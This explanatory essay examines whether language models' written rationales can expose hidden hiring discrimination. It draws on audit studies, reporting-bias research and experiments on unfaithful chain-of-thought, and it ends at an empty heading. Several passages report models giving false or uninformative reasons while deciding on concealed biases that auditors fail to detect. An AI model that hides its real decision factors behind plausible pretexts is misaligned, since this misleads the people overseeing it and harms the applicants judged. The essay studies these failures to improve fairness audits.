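# What a language model's written reasons can and cannot show about hidden discrimination

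## Written reasons as evidence of bias

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. Employers now use them to screen job applications, and the models can also write a reason for each decision. These reasons are easy to collect and read, so anyone checking a hiring system for discrimination will be tempted to look for it there.

Suppose an employer gives a language model two applications for a job as shift manager. The résumés are identical except for the names, Greg Baker and Jamal Jones. The model selects Baker for an interview and rejects Jones, citing "limited leadership experience", even though Baker has the same experience. An auditor who compared the two files would see that something was wrong, though not yet what. The reason would look ordinary and relevant to the job if the auditor saw only Jones's file.

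### How a model comes to write such a sentence

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model learns to predict how documents such as news articles and forum threads continue. *The persona selection model*, a summary by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. People who reject applicants often write phrases like "limited leadership experience", so a model that can continue their documents will readily produce such phrases.

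In post-training, developers then reinforce knowledgeable and helpful replies and suppress ineffective or harmful ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the remark about leadership is roughly what a courteous, competent assistant would write when acting as a recruiter. Anthropic is less sure how completely the theory explains model behaviour.

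Neither stage requires the sentence to describe the computation that led to the rejection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic. When a Claude model added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without that guide. If hiring works the same way, a model could learn one set of regularities for sorting applicants and a separate set for explaining its decisions.

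A model can also justify a decision it never made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) states the outcome in the prompt, asks the model to explain it, and then asks the same model to justify the opposite outcome for the same person. This request makes sense only because the model can write fluent reasons for either outcome.

The order of writing matters too. Let *x* be the application, *c* the written reasons, *y* the decision and *M* the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the case where reasons come first as two draws:

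*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*), then *y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

The model produces reasons from the application, then a decision from the application and the reasons together. Where the decision comes first, the draws run the other way:

*y* ~ *M*(· | *x*), then *c* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *y*)

Reasons written after a decision cannot have caused it, and at best describe a consideration that was already at work. Reasons written beforehand can affect the decision, but the application *x*, including the name, is still an input to *y*. The name can therefore influence the decision directly, regardless of what the model writes in its reasons.

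### Rationales and faithfulness

A *rationale* is the set of reasons a model writes for a decision, before or after giving it. A *chain of thought* is a rationale the model writes step by step before its answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale names the factors that changed the decision.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard with four parts. First, the stated steps must be causally relevant. If the model would still reject Jones after someone replaced "limited leadership experience" with "extensive leadership experience", that step did not affect the decision. Second, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, not on a hidden factor that the reasoning disguises. Third, the account must disclose every critical cause. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound, though they allow that a faithful account of bad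 reasoning will itself be bad. A simplified account is enough if it gets the important causes right, so it need not record every internal computation.

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as a falsehood. A model's computation runs through many parts at once, so any explanation in ordinary sentences has to compress it. Jones's name might lower the model's estimate of the value of his supervisory work, and that lower estimate might then produce the rejection. Leadership would then be a real cause of the rejection, and the rationale would be incomplete rather than false. The objection is fair for rationales in general, but it is little help to an auditor of discrimination, because the rationale still omits the effect of the name, which is what the auditor is trying to detect.

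A rationale discloses a factor only when it cites that factor as a reason. A model that repeats "Jamal Jones" while summarising the résumé has only mentioned the name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to define an *unverbalized bias* as an attribute that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as justification. "Bias" is descriptive here and would include an unstated taste for formal prose, so somebody still has to judge whether a given factor is unfair for a given job.

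### Reading the text or counting the decisions

A *text-based audit* examines what a person or a model wrote, such as rationales, rejection letters or job advertisements. *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models* (2022), for example, examines text from employers. It classes an advertisement as explicitly discriminatory if the wording refers directly to a demographic group, and classes all other discriminatory wording as implicit. The definition of explicit discrimination draws on Dutch equal-treatment law. "Implicit" here describes the wording, not the writer's state of mind.

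An *outcome audit* examines the decisions and each applicant's group, not the reasons given. A common measure is the *callback gap*, the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of applicants who reach the next stage. Ordinary hiring records are hard to interpret because the groups may differ in ways an employer saw and a researcher did not. Bertrand and Duflo (2015), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, call it hopeless to try to observe everything the decision-maker observed. Adding more controls can make the estimate less accurate, because discrimination may already have affected the controlled variables, such as schooling.

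In a *paired test*, the tester avoids this problem by submitting two applications that differ in one attribute and comparing the decisions. This makes it an outcome audit with a controlled input. Early versions sent trained people to apply in person. Critics pointed out that no two people match in every respect, and that testers who knew the study's purpose might unintentionally produce the result they expected. Researchers therefore turned to fictitious résumés. The names Greg Baker and Jamal Jones come from the lists that one such experiment used in Boston and Chicago.

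An auditor needs to test a model on many pairs, and can run as many as the budget allows. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same file can pass on one run and fail on the next, and the result for the Baker and Jones pair alone might be due to chance. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 pairs. Only the Baker version advances in 90 of them, and only the Jones version advances in 30. The pairs with matching decisions cancel out, so the gap is (90 − 30) / 1,000, or 6 percentage points in Baker's favour. If the split were 60 and 60, the same number of pairs would have differing decisions, but the gap would be zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard statistical check, to judge whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would produce.

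A paired test cannot establish motive. Bertrand and Duflo note that audit studies typically leave open why the decision-maker treated the two applicants differently, which is partly why written reasons are so attractive as evidence.

### Who would write the real reason down

People who treat groups unequally differ in whether they know it and whether they admit it. An employer who discriminates openly gives the person's group as the reason for the decision. In *covert discrimination*, the decision-maker knows about the unequal treatment and hides it behind a *pretext*, an acceptable reason given in place of the real one. EBSCO's *Overt/expressed vs. covert discrimination* says covert discrimination often passes for neutral or fair practice. *Implicit bias* is unequal treatment or association that the decision-maker does not notice or cannot report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's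 *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but might still hire men over equally qualified women.

Covert discrimination differs from implicit bias, though the literature sometimes conflates them. The same encyclopedia entry reports a common view on which a bias is implicit if a person is "unwilling or unable" to report it. That definition covers both people who conceal a bias and people who don't know they have one. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, since recent findings cast doubt on whether people really are unaware of their implicit biases, but it affects what we should expect them to write. A covert discriminator who writes "limited leadership experience" knows that the phrase is a cover, while Frank writes it sincerely. Nobody could tell the two notes apart in the personnel file, but the covert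 discriminator might reveal the real reason in a private message, an anonymous post or a courtroom, whereas Frank is not hiding a reason that he could reveal.

Economists also classify discrimination by motive. *Taste-based discrimination* comes from dislike of a group or reluctance to deal with its members, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker's "taste for discrimination". *Statistical discrimination* means judging an individual by beliefs about the group's average. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) gives the example of an employer who thinks people with criminal records make poor workers, believes that Black applicants are more likely to have one, and cannot check whether a particular applicant does. The employer then rates a Black applicant lower because of that belief about the group. The council points out that this is illegal in hiring, even where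 someone might call it economically rational.

Discrimination based on dislike is not always clearly distinct from discrimination based on belief. The National Research Council reserves the term "statistical discrimination" for decisions based on beliefs that match the real distributions, and treats decisions based on prejudiced stereotypes as indistinguishable from explicit prejudice. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) argues that beliefs about groups are often wrong, and that researchers who overlook this will mistake the error for dislike. *Implicit Discrimination* (Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan, 2005) notes that both of these economists' accounts assume people discriminate consciously, and adds unintended discrimination as a third possibility.

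Of these people, the one who reasons from group averages is probably the most likely to put that reasoning in writing. Bertrand and Duflo call this statistical discrimination "more easily defendable" than taste-based discrimination. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours* notes that economics textbooks, lectures and media tend to present it as efficient and profit-maximising, which makes it easy to justify. Even so, it probably appears more often in general remarks about a type of worker than in a rejected applicant's file, where it could become evidence in a lawsuit. Someone who dislikes a group has less to gain from saying so, at least under their own name, and someone with an implicit bias is not aware of a bias to write about. If this is right, written records over-represent the forms of discrimination that people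 find respectable.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on rationales runs as follows.

1. Some employers treat applicants unequally because of the group they belong to.
2. Those employers rarely write this down. Some conceal it, and some do not know it.
3. The text from which models learn therefore pairs rejections with acceptable reasons far more often than with discriminatory ones, including rejections where a discriminatory reason was decisive.
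4. Models learn to give reasons from that text, and post-training pushes them further towards acceptable answers.
5. So a model's rationales will rarely cite a protected attribute such as race or sex, whether or not the attribute changed the decision.
6. So a text-based audit that finds no such citation provides little evidence that the model is fair.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about people, and step 3 adds a claim about *reporting bias*, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Step 3 is easier to challenge than it looks, because writing about hiring includes court judgments, memoirs and social science as well as rejection letters, and these other sources describe discrimination at length. Step 4 could fail if developers trained a model to flag its own use of demographic details. Experimenters can check step 5 directly by changing one detail and reading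 what the model writes.

The move from step 5 to step 6 depends on how two probabilities compare: the chance that a rationale omits the name when the name changed the decision, and the chance that it omits the name when the name did not. If these are 98% and 100%, an auditor who reads one rationale that omits the name should multiply the prior odds that the name mattered by 0.98, which hardly changes them. If they were 40% and 100%, the same omission would be much stronger evidence that the name did not matter. Step 6 also concerns only what rationales leave out. If a model cited weak leadership more often against applicants named Jones than against applicants named Baker with the same résumés, an auditor could find the pattern by comparing many rationales, even if it was not visible in any single one.

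### Whose bias

An auditor who reads "limited leadership experience" in a model's rationale might be looking for the model's own bias, and want to know whether Jones's name changed the decision and whether the rationale shows that it did. Or the auditor might be looking for bias in the people whose writing or decisions the model learned from, and want to know whether the rationale shows how employers treat people like Jones.

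*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical man in charge of hiring who feels threatened by women he considers "too competent" and hires women only if they interviewed below average. When an algorithm learns from his recruits' later performance, the only women in the training data are those he hired. The paper attributes the resulting discrimination to the skewed data, not to a fault in how the algorithm uses them. An audit of the algorithm's decisions could detect the harm to women without revealing anything about the man's motive.

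A model might also learn employers' stock phrases from their letters without learning whom they turned away, because the letters seldom record that. Its reasons would then sound like a biased employer's even though its decisions were even-handed. Or post-training might give a model a preference that no employer in the training text had. A paired test on the model measures the model's own bias. To trace that bias to employers, a researcher also needs evidence of what employers did and some reason to think the model's bias came from it.

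The terms used for human discrimination do not fit models neatly either. Covert discrimination requires a decision-maker who knows the real reason and hides it, and a rationale that leaves out the real reason does not establish that a model is doing this. Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately exclude intent from their definition. For someone relying on the rationale to catch bias, the omission does the same damage whether or not it is deliberate.

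## Why concealed reasons leave little trace in training text

The case against relying on rationales depends on the claim that discriminatory reasons for rejections seldom appear in the text models learn from. Researchers have studied a milder version of this problem for more than a decade, in which people leave things out because everybody already knows them.

### What people leave out because it is obvious

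*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often things happen with how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Knext, a program that extracts general facts from text, found almost a million times that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen.

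They trace the gap to two habits. Writers leave out what readers can fill in for themselves, a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, and they dwell on what they expect readers to find interesting. A program that assumes things happen as often in the world as they appear in text will therefore make mistakes.

Colour gives a convenient test, because people can report what colour things are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with word counts and with language models of the time, such as GPT-2. In Google's corpus of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", presumably because nobody needs to be told that a banana is yellow. The models' colour estimates were closer to the skewed text than to the human ratings.

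Larger models overcame some of this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on GPT-3 and PaLM, then among the largest models. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM model 80.8%. The researchers could not say how the models did this. Longer passages in the training text may describe an object's usual colour, or the models may have learned that a word like "most" signals the typical case.

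So a model can recover a fact that people seldom state, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the evidence might come from remarks people make for other reasons. A reader can infer from "Both my legs hurt" that people normally have two legs, and from "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses often break.

Larger models and more data are not always enough, however. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images and their captions. People captioning a photograph rarely mention where things are relative to each other, what is absent, or what happened before or after. In one collection of about two billion captions, an estimated 0.1% described a spatial relation. Models trained on that collection did badly on questions about position, absence and time, and training larger models on more captions barely helped.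 Asking captioners for these details worked much better. Of 100 captions written under ordinary instructions, 2 described something absent, compared with 52 when the researchers asked for such details about the same images.

### Why concealment is a harder case

An employer who hides a reason replaces it with a different one, chosen from those that honest employers also use. This is unlike omitting "yellow" to save the reader's time, which leaves a gap any reader can fill. A researcher also cannot do what Kamath and colleagues did and ask for the missing detail, because the rejection letter already gives a reason why the applicant failed.

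Bias that people deliberately hide may also leave less indirect evidence in their writing than implicit bias, which they cannot report. Suppose a manager writes of an applicant, "She has young children but is very committed." The "but" suggests that the manager expects mothers to be less committed. A manager with an implicit bias does not notice that expectation and so has no reason to delete the word. A covert discriminator who has taken legal advice will probably delete the whole sentence.

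### Two worlds with the same letters

Suppose that employers in two worlds, A and B, each reject 1,000 applicants and write "poor fit" in 190 of the rejection letters. In world A, employers rejected 100 of those 190 applicants because of their origin and meant the phrase only in the other 90 letters. In world B, employers meant it in all 190. No letter in either world shows where the applicant comes from.

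| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that turned on origin | 100 | 0 |
| Honest "poor fit" letters | 90 | 190 |
| All "poor fit" letters | 190 | 190 |
| Letters that give other reasons | 810 | 810 |

The two sets of letters are identical. In world A, 100 of the 190 "poor fit" letters are pretexts, or 53%, and in world B none are. Someone who has only the letters and wants to know which world they came from would update as follows:

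odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × P(letters | A) / P(letters | B)

Both worlds produce exactly these letters, so the fraction is 1 and even a careful reading of the letters leaves the odds unchanged.

A language model is in the same position as the reader. Pretraining adjusts the model to make its training documents more probable, and those documents are the same in both worlds. Training the same initial model on either world's letters would therefore produce the same result, a model that writes "poor fit" in about 19% of rejections.

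Comparing decisions across groups does distinguish the two worlds. Suppose 2,000 equally qualified people apply in each world, half of them foreign-born. In world A, employers reject 450 people from each group for honest reasons and another 100 foreign-born applicants because of their origin. So 45% of foreign-born applicants and 55% of the others get callbacks, a gap of 10 percentage points. In world B, employers reject 500 people from each group, and there is no gap.

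Real employers conceal their reasons less thoroughly than those in world A, and field experiments are needed to show how much the two differ. But a few admissions would not change much. If 5 of the 100 employers in world A admitted the real reason, anyone who took the letters at face value would conclude that origin decided 0.5% of rejections, when the true figure is 10%. A model trained on those letters would cite origin about as rarely as they do.

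The result depends on the letters not showing who received them. If they included names, a researcher could sort them by the applicants' likely origin. If the honest "poor fit" letters were split evenly between foreign-born and other applicants, foreign-born applicants would have received 145 of the 190 letters in world A and 95 in world B. Finding this difference would still require comparing groups, because each letter on its own would look the same in both worlds.

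### What post-training does to the wording

People conceal discriminatory reasons, so few of them appear in the text a model is trained on. During post-training, developers also discourage models from voicing prejudice. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) lists direct preference optimisation (DPO) among the methods that providers use for this. In DPO, developers assemble pairs of responses to the same request, mark one of each pair as preferred, and train the model to raise that response's probability relative to the other's.

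Suppose both responses in a pair reject Jamal Jones. One adds that customers would rather deal with someone of their own background, and the other cites limited leadership experience. The developers prefer the second. Let *x* be the application, *y* the rejection, *c*₁ the acceptable reason and *c*₂ the prejudiced one. If the decision comes first, the quantity that training pushes up is

log *p*(*y*, *c*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*, *c*₂ | *x*) = log *p*(*c*₁ | *x*, *y*) − log *p*(*c*₂ | *x*, *y*)

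The log probability of the decision, log *p*(*y* | *x*), appears in both terms on the left and cancels. (DPO also measures this difference against the model before training, and the decision cancels there too.) Training on this pair therefore directly affects which reason the model gives, but not whether it rejects Jones. His chances might still change as a side effect, since the same network produces both the decision and the reason. To train directly for equal treatment, the developers would have to compare his file with Greg Baker's.

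Some evidence suggests that a bias can survive this kind of training. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reports that biased internal states can still affect decisions in leading models whose outputs appear fair. The effect occurred almost entirely in one demographic direction. This finding suggests that the bias could affect a decision, but it doesn't establish that it does so in ordinary use.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect the filter to be uneven. In its experiment, a model judges how far to trust a reporter over twelve rounds, learning after each whether the report was true. The researchers randomly varied the reporter's description and compared the model's trust with the mathematically correct level. They found that models ignored useful information when a description of identity triggered their fairness norms, and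 that the trigger was the wording rather than the group described. If models behave the same way in hiring, the word "foreign-born" in a file might make a model cautious where a foreign-sounding name would not.

Developers can also filter a model's reasoning while it is making a decision. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate scorer to give less weight to biased reasoning. The scorer was trained on 255,000 reasoning steps, which GPT-4o-mini labeled according to whether they relied on stereotypes or other unfair shortcuts. Such a scorer should flag the remark about customers' backgrounds, but it would probably not flag "limited leadership experience", because that is a good reason when it is true.

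Models still mention sensitive attributes. In one study, GPT-4o-mini marked 53,500 reasoning steps as biased, about a fifth of the total, although the researchers had chosen the models partly to obtain biased reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on three decision tasks. Of the combinations of model and attribute for which they reported no unverbalized bias, they excluded 83% because the model had openly cited the attribute. Many of these attributes were ordinary details of an application, but some were demographic.

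Post-training can also change the decisions themselves. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after this stage on invented candidates with stated demographics. Demographics had small effects on the pre-trained models' decisions and far larger effects after instruction tuning. Overall, the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. A bias that appears mainly after post-training is poor evidence about employers, even if the model's rationales conceal it as well as an employer's would.

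### Where people do write it down

Rejection letters are a small part of what people write about hiring. Gordon and Van Durme observe that reporting bias varies by genre; sports pages, for example, over-report matches compared with crimes. Writing about discrimination should vary too. Some people who would never put a prejudice in a personnel file will post it under a pseudonym, and judges and social scientists expose disguised discrimination as part of their work.

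This is a good objection to any claim that the text as a whole contains no evidence. Suppose that in world A, 5 of the 100 applicants rejected over their origin go to court, and the judges explain in their rulings that "poor fit" was a pretext. World B has no such rulings, so a reader who had the rulings as well as the letters could tell the worlds apart. That reader would still not know that there were 95 more pretexts, or which of the other 185 "poor fit" letters contained them.

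More important for an audit, a model that can explain pretexts may still not disclose its own. A model trained on court judgments may well give an expert answer when a user asks what "poor fit" can conceal, but those judgments describe other people's conduct in the third person. When a user asks the model to reject Jones, the closest examples in its training text are rejection letters, and employers almost never add to a letter that the stated reason is false. Training on more judgments makes a model better at continuing judgments but need not make it more likely to disclose a false reason in a letter. To do that, the model would also have to detect what had changed its own decision, and no amount of training text about employers guarantees that it can.

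Anonymous posts come closer to admissions because the writer speaks in the first person. But someone who boasts on a forum about throwing out certain applications seldom attaches the applications or the letters sent to applicants. A model can learn from such posts that some people think this way, and how they talk, without learning to connect a particular application with a hidden motive. Post-training also makes the model less likely to talk like them.

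The last objection is that associations between groups and outcomes survive in text that states no motive. News reports and staff biographies, for example, show who holds which jobs. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models learn from such patterns about who does what to whom, using 1,215 pairs of sentences and five models, the newest from 2023. The models almost always rated sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" as more probable than sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, in preferring sentences like "The nanny tutored the boy" to sentences like "The boy tutored the nanny".

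In the same way, a model could learn that managers tend to have certain names, and could then rate applicants accordingly, even if no employer had written down a prejudice. The objection is correct, but it makes rationales less trustworthy, because it shows how bias could affect decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. The weaker result on the nanny and the boy also matters for pretexts, because these older models learned what can happen more reliably than what is likely. A model might similarly learn that "poor fit" can be a pretext without reliably learning whether it is one in 5% or 53% of the letters that use it.

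### Training a model on clean reasons

The most direct way to test the theory would be to train a model on biased decisions paired with reasons that don't reveal the bias, then check the model's decisions and written reasons. No published experiment appears to have done this for hiring, though experiments in other settings have tested parts of the theory.

The closest experiment is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed details. Each model learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the details. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions by that rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to cite a false rule based on entirely different details. The researchers kept only models that followed their hidden rule more than 95% of the time, so the models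 kept from the third group gave false reasons while still deciding by the hidden rule.

An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others. For the models that explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanations raised the auditor's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. For the models that cited a false rule, its accuracy was 75.0% without the explanations and 73.1% with them. The margins of error overlap, so the false explanations may not have made its predictions worse, but they clearly didn't improve them. They did mislead the auditor about the rule. It named details from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

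These models learned false reasons because the researchers supplied them. This shows that such training can work, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect. The false rule was also as tidy as the true one, whereas an employer's pretexts need only sound plausible. The explanations also came after the decision, so they could not influence it.

A model may also learn to ignore the reasons it writes before its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic with one written intermediate step. Numbers wrapped around at 97, so a correct example was 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The researchers randomly corrupted some of the intermediate steps but left the final answers correct. With little corruption, the models worked from the written step, and changing it changed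 the answer. Past a threshold, they increasingly computed the answer directly from the original problem while still writing out a step that no longer affected the result.

A pretext resembles a corrupted step because it sits between the application and the decision without explaining the decision. If pretexts are common enough in the training data, a model might predict decisions better by ignoring the stated reason and using the application directly. The comparison is loose because the researchers' errors were random, while employers choose pretexts to fit the outcome, so a well-chosen pretext might still predict rejection well. When skipping the written step required harder arithmetic, it also took more corruption before the models began to skip it.

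A medical experiment tested what happens when a model learns biased decisions without any reasons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to give biased answers to exam-style questions. The biases were to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and to choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained only the choice of answer. When they later asked for step-by-step reasoning, its style came from the original model.

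Learning a biased decision does not necessarily make a model hide it. The share of biased answers whose reasoning openly used the bias varied from model to model, and an AI auditor that could only question the models was much more successful where that share was high (a correlation of 0.79). Across 163 trained models, auditors found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Medicine is probably a favourable case for such openness, though, because doctors routinely cite a patient's age and sex as reasons, while recruiters have been taught not to.

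The same researchers also give a reason for caution about experiments of this kind, including Pando. They re-examined 80 Pando models that had learned to give no explanation. Relative to the original model, these models' scores had fallen to 85.7% on a test of conversation and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Narrow training can damage a model's ability to explain anything, and an auditor could mistake that damage for concealment.

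An experiment on hiring would need four versions of one model, all trained on the same applications. Two would be trained on fair decisions and two on biased ones. In each pair, one version would be given honest reasons for the decisions and the other acceptable but uninformative reasons. If the theory is right, the version trained on biased decisions and uninformative reasons would show a callback gap in paired tests but cite origin no more often than the versions trained on fair decisions. However, a pretrained model would still be influenced by what it had learned about pretexts. To exclude that influence, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text whose hidden reasons they knew, as Wang, Alazali and Zhong did with arithmetic.

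## What employers say and what they do

Field experiments give good evidence that some employers treat applicants unequally because of the group the applicants belong to. The evidence that these employers rarely admit it comes mostly from comparing what they say with how they treat applicants.

### Matched applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback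 rate about as much as eight more years of work experience would have.

Employers who advertised themselves as Equal Opportunity Employers treated applicants with Black names no better than other employers did. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. Getting more experience, if an employer had suggested it, would therefore probably have done little to help an applicant with a Black name.

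The experiment could not show which employers discriminated. About 88% of them treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the white names and 3.5% the Black names. Across the whole sample, that difference is far too large to be chance, but an employer who called only an applicant with a white name might have picked at random from several similar applicants.

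In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) tested each company many times so that they could judge companies individually. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Within 30 days the companies had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The average gap was smaller than in Boston and Chicago, but the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

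The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. Even at those companies, they could show only that there was discrimination in at least 20% of the jobs, so any particular rejection might still have been fair. It also matters to look at companies separately for gender, because some favoured men and others favoured women, even though men and women had almost the same contact rate overall.

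These gaps do not seem to be fading. *Do black lives matter to employers?* (2022) cites a meta-analysis that found no change in discrimination against Black applicants in the United States between 1989 and 2015. In the paper's own experiment in Boston and Philadelphia, callback rates before a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 were 24.5% for white applicants and 17.9% for Black applicants.

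The researchers who ran these experiments did not ask employers for their reasons. Kline and colleagues write that the patterns might come from official hiring practices or from the implicit biases of individual staff. They also found much smaller racial gaps at companies whose replies came from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment. Local managers' discretion may therefore partly explain the gaps, although companies that centralise recruitment probably differ in other ways.

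### The same employers, asked and tested

A study in Milwaukee directly compared what employers said with what they did. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2002) sent pairs of young men to apply in person for entry-level jobs. The two men in each pair were of the same race, and one presented himself as having a felony drug conviction. The white pair tested 150 employers and the Black pair 200, according to *The mark of a criminal record*, a shorter account of the work.

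Some months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers, and 177 took part (Pager, 2005, *Consequences of a Criminal Record for Employment Opportunity in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 2002*). The interviewers described an applicant called Chad, whose qualifications and drug conviction closely matched those of the men who had applied. They told some employers that Chad was white and others that he was Black. Pager and Lincoln Quillian published the comparison in 2005, and Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* (2005) summarises the result.

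| Applicants with a drug conviction | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who said they were likely to hire him | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Employers who called him back | 17% | 5% |
| Callback rate relative to white applicants without a conviction | 50% | 15% |

The first two rows are not quite comparable, because employers on the telephone only had to decide whether Chad was acceptable, whereas the real applicants had competitors. The third row adjusts for this by treating the 34% callback rate of white applicants without a conviction as the maximum for anyone with these qualifications. After this adjustment, the difference between what employers said and what they did is only marginally significant for white applicants with a conviction, but remains large for Black applicants. Competition also can't explain why race made almost no difference in the survey but a threefold difference in callbacks.

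An individual employer's answer was a poor predictor of what that employer had done. Among employers in both parts of the study, 7 of the 96 who said they were likely to hire such an applicant had called one back, compared with 4 of the 60 who said they were unlikely to. These numbers are small, and the person who answered the telephone may not have been the one who read the application.

Pager warns against concluding that the employers lied. They openly objected to criminal records in general. More than half said they would not take an applicant with an unspecified record, and more than 70% would not take one convicted of a property or violent crime. They also misdescribed habits that they had little obvious reason to hide. About 61% said they always checked references and another 31% said they sometimes did, but of the 350 employers tested, only four called the numbers the applicants had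 given. Most who check references say they wait until after the interview, which explains part of the difference, but 14% claimed to check beforehand.

Race is a more sensitive subject. Pager suggests that employers who heard about a Black applicant may have given more favorable answers, deliberately or without noticing. Employers may also have answered sincerely and then reacted differently when a young Black man walked in.

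People can also sound more prejudiced than they act. In 1930 the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple, and in 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and similar places, only one business refused them service. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these businesses would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no. Refusing by letter was easy and respectable at the time, but turning guests away in person would have caused a scene. In Milwaukee, discriminating was easier than admitting to it, because an employer can ignore an application without explaining why.

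### Employers who talked openly about race

Some employers do state their views. *"We'd Love to Hire Them, But…"* (Kirschenman and Neckerman, 1991) reports on interviews with 185 employers in and around Chicago. Many of the employers generalised freely about the work habits of racial and ethnic groups and were especially negative about Black men from the inner city.

The setting probably made employers more willing to talk. The interviews were long and partly open-ended, more like a conversation than a test. The questions were about the workforce in general, so no one had to explain a particular rejection. The interviewers were academics, not regulators or rejected applicants. Employers could also present their views as practical knowledge about productivity. Kirschenman and Neckerman found that some employers spoke only of race, while others distinguished between Black applicants by class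 and neighbourhood and took certain combinations of these traits as a sign of a poor worker.

A remark about a neighbourhood can reflect a judgment about race. CommonWealth Magazine's *Employers look for skills but act on stereotypes* describes managers who spoke of inner-city workers in largely the same terms as workers of colour. Pager thinks it likely that many employers are sincere when they say they support equal opportunity, yet justify their decisions by an applicant's neighbourhood or friends.

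These interviews are an important exception to the claim that employers keep quiet. They also fit the expectation that people express beliefs about a group's average more readily than dislike of the group. But a researcher had to ask for these remarks, which were recorded in transcripts and academic articles.

Employers' frank remarks are also a poor measure of who discriminates. Pager (2009) cites the social scientists Philip Moss and Chris Tilly, who found that businesses where many managers complained about Black workers' motivation were more likely to hire Black men. Managers who employ more Black workers may have more occasions to complain about them. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who ranked these businesses by their managers' remarks could have put them in the wrong order.

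### How people arrive at an acceptable reason

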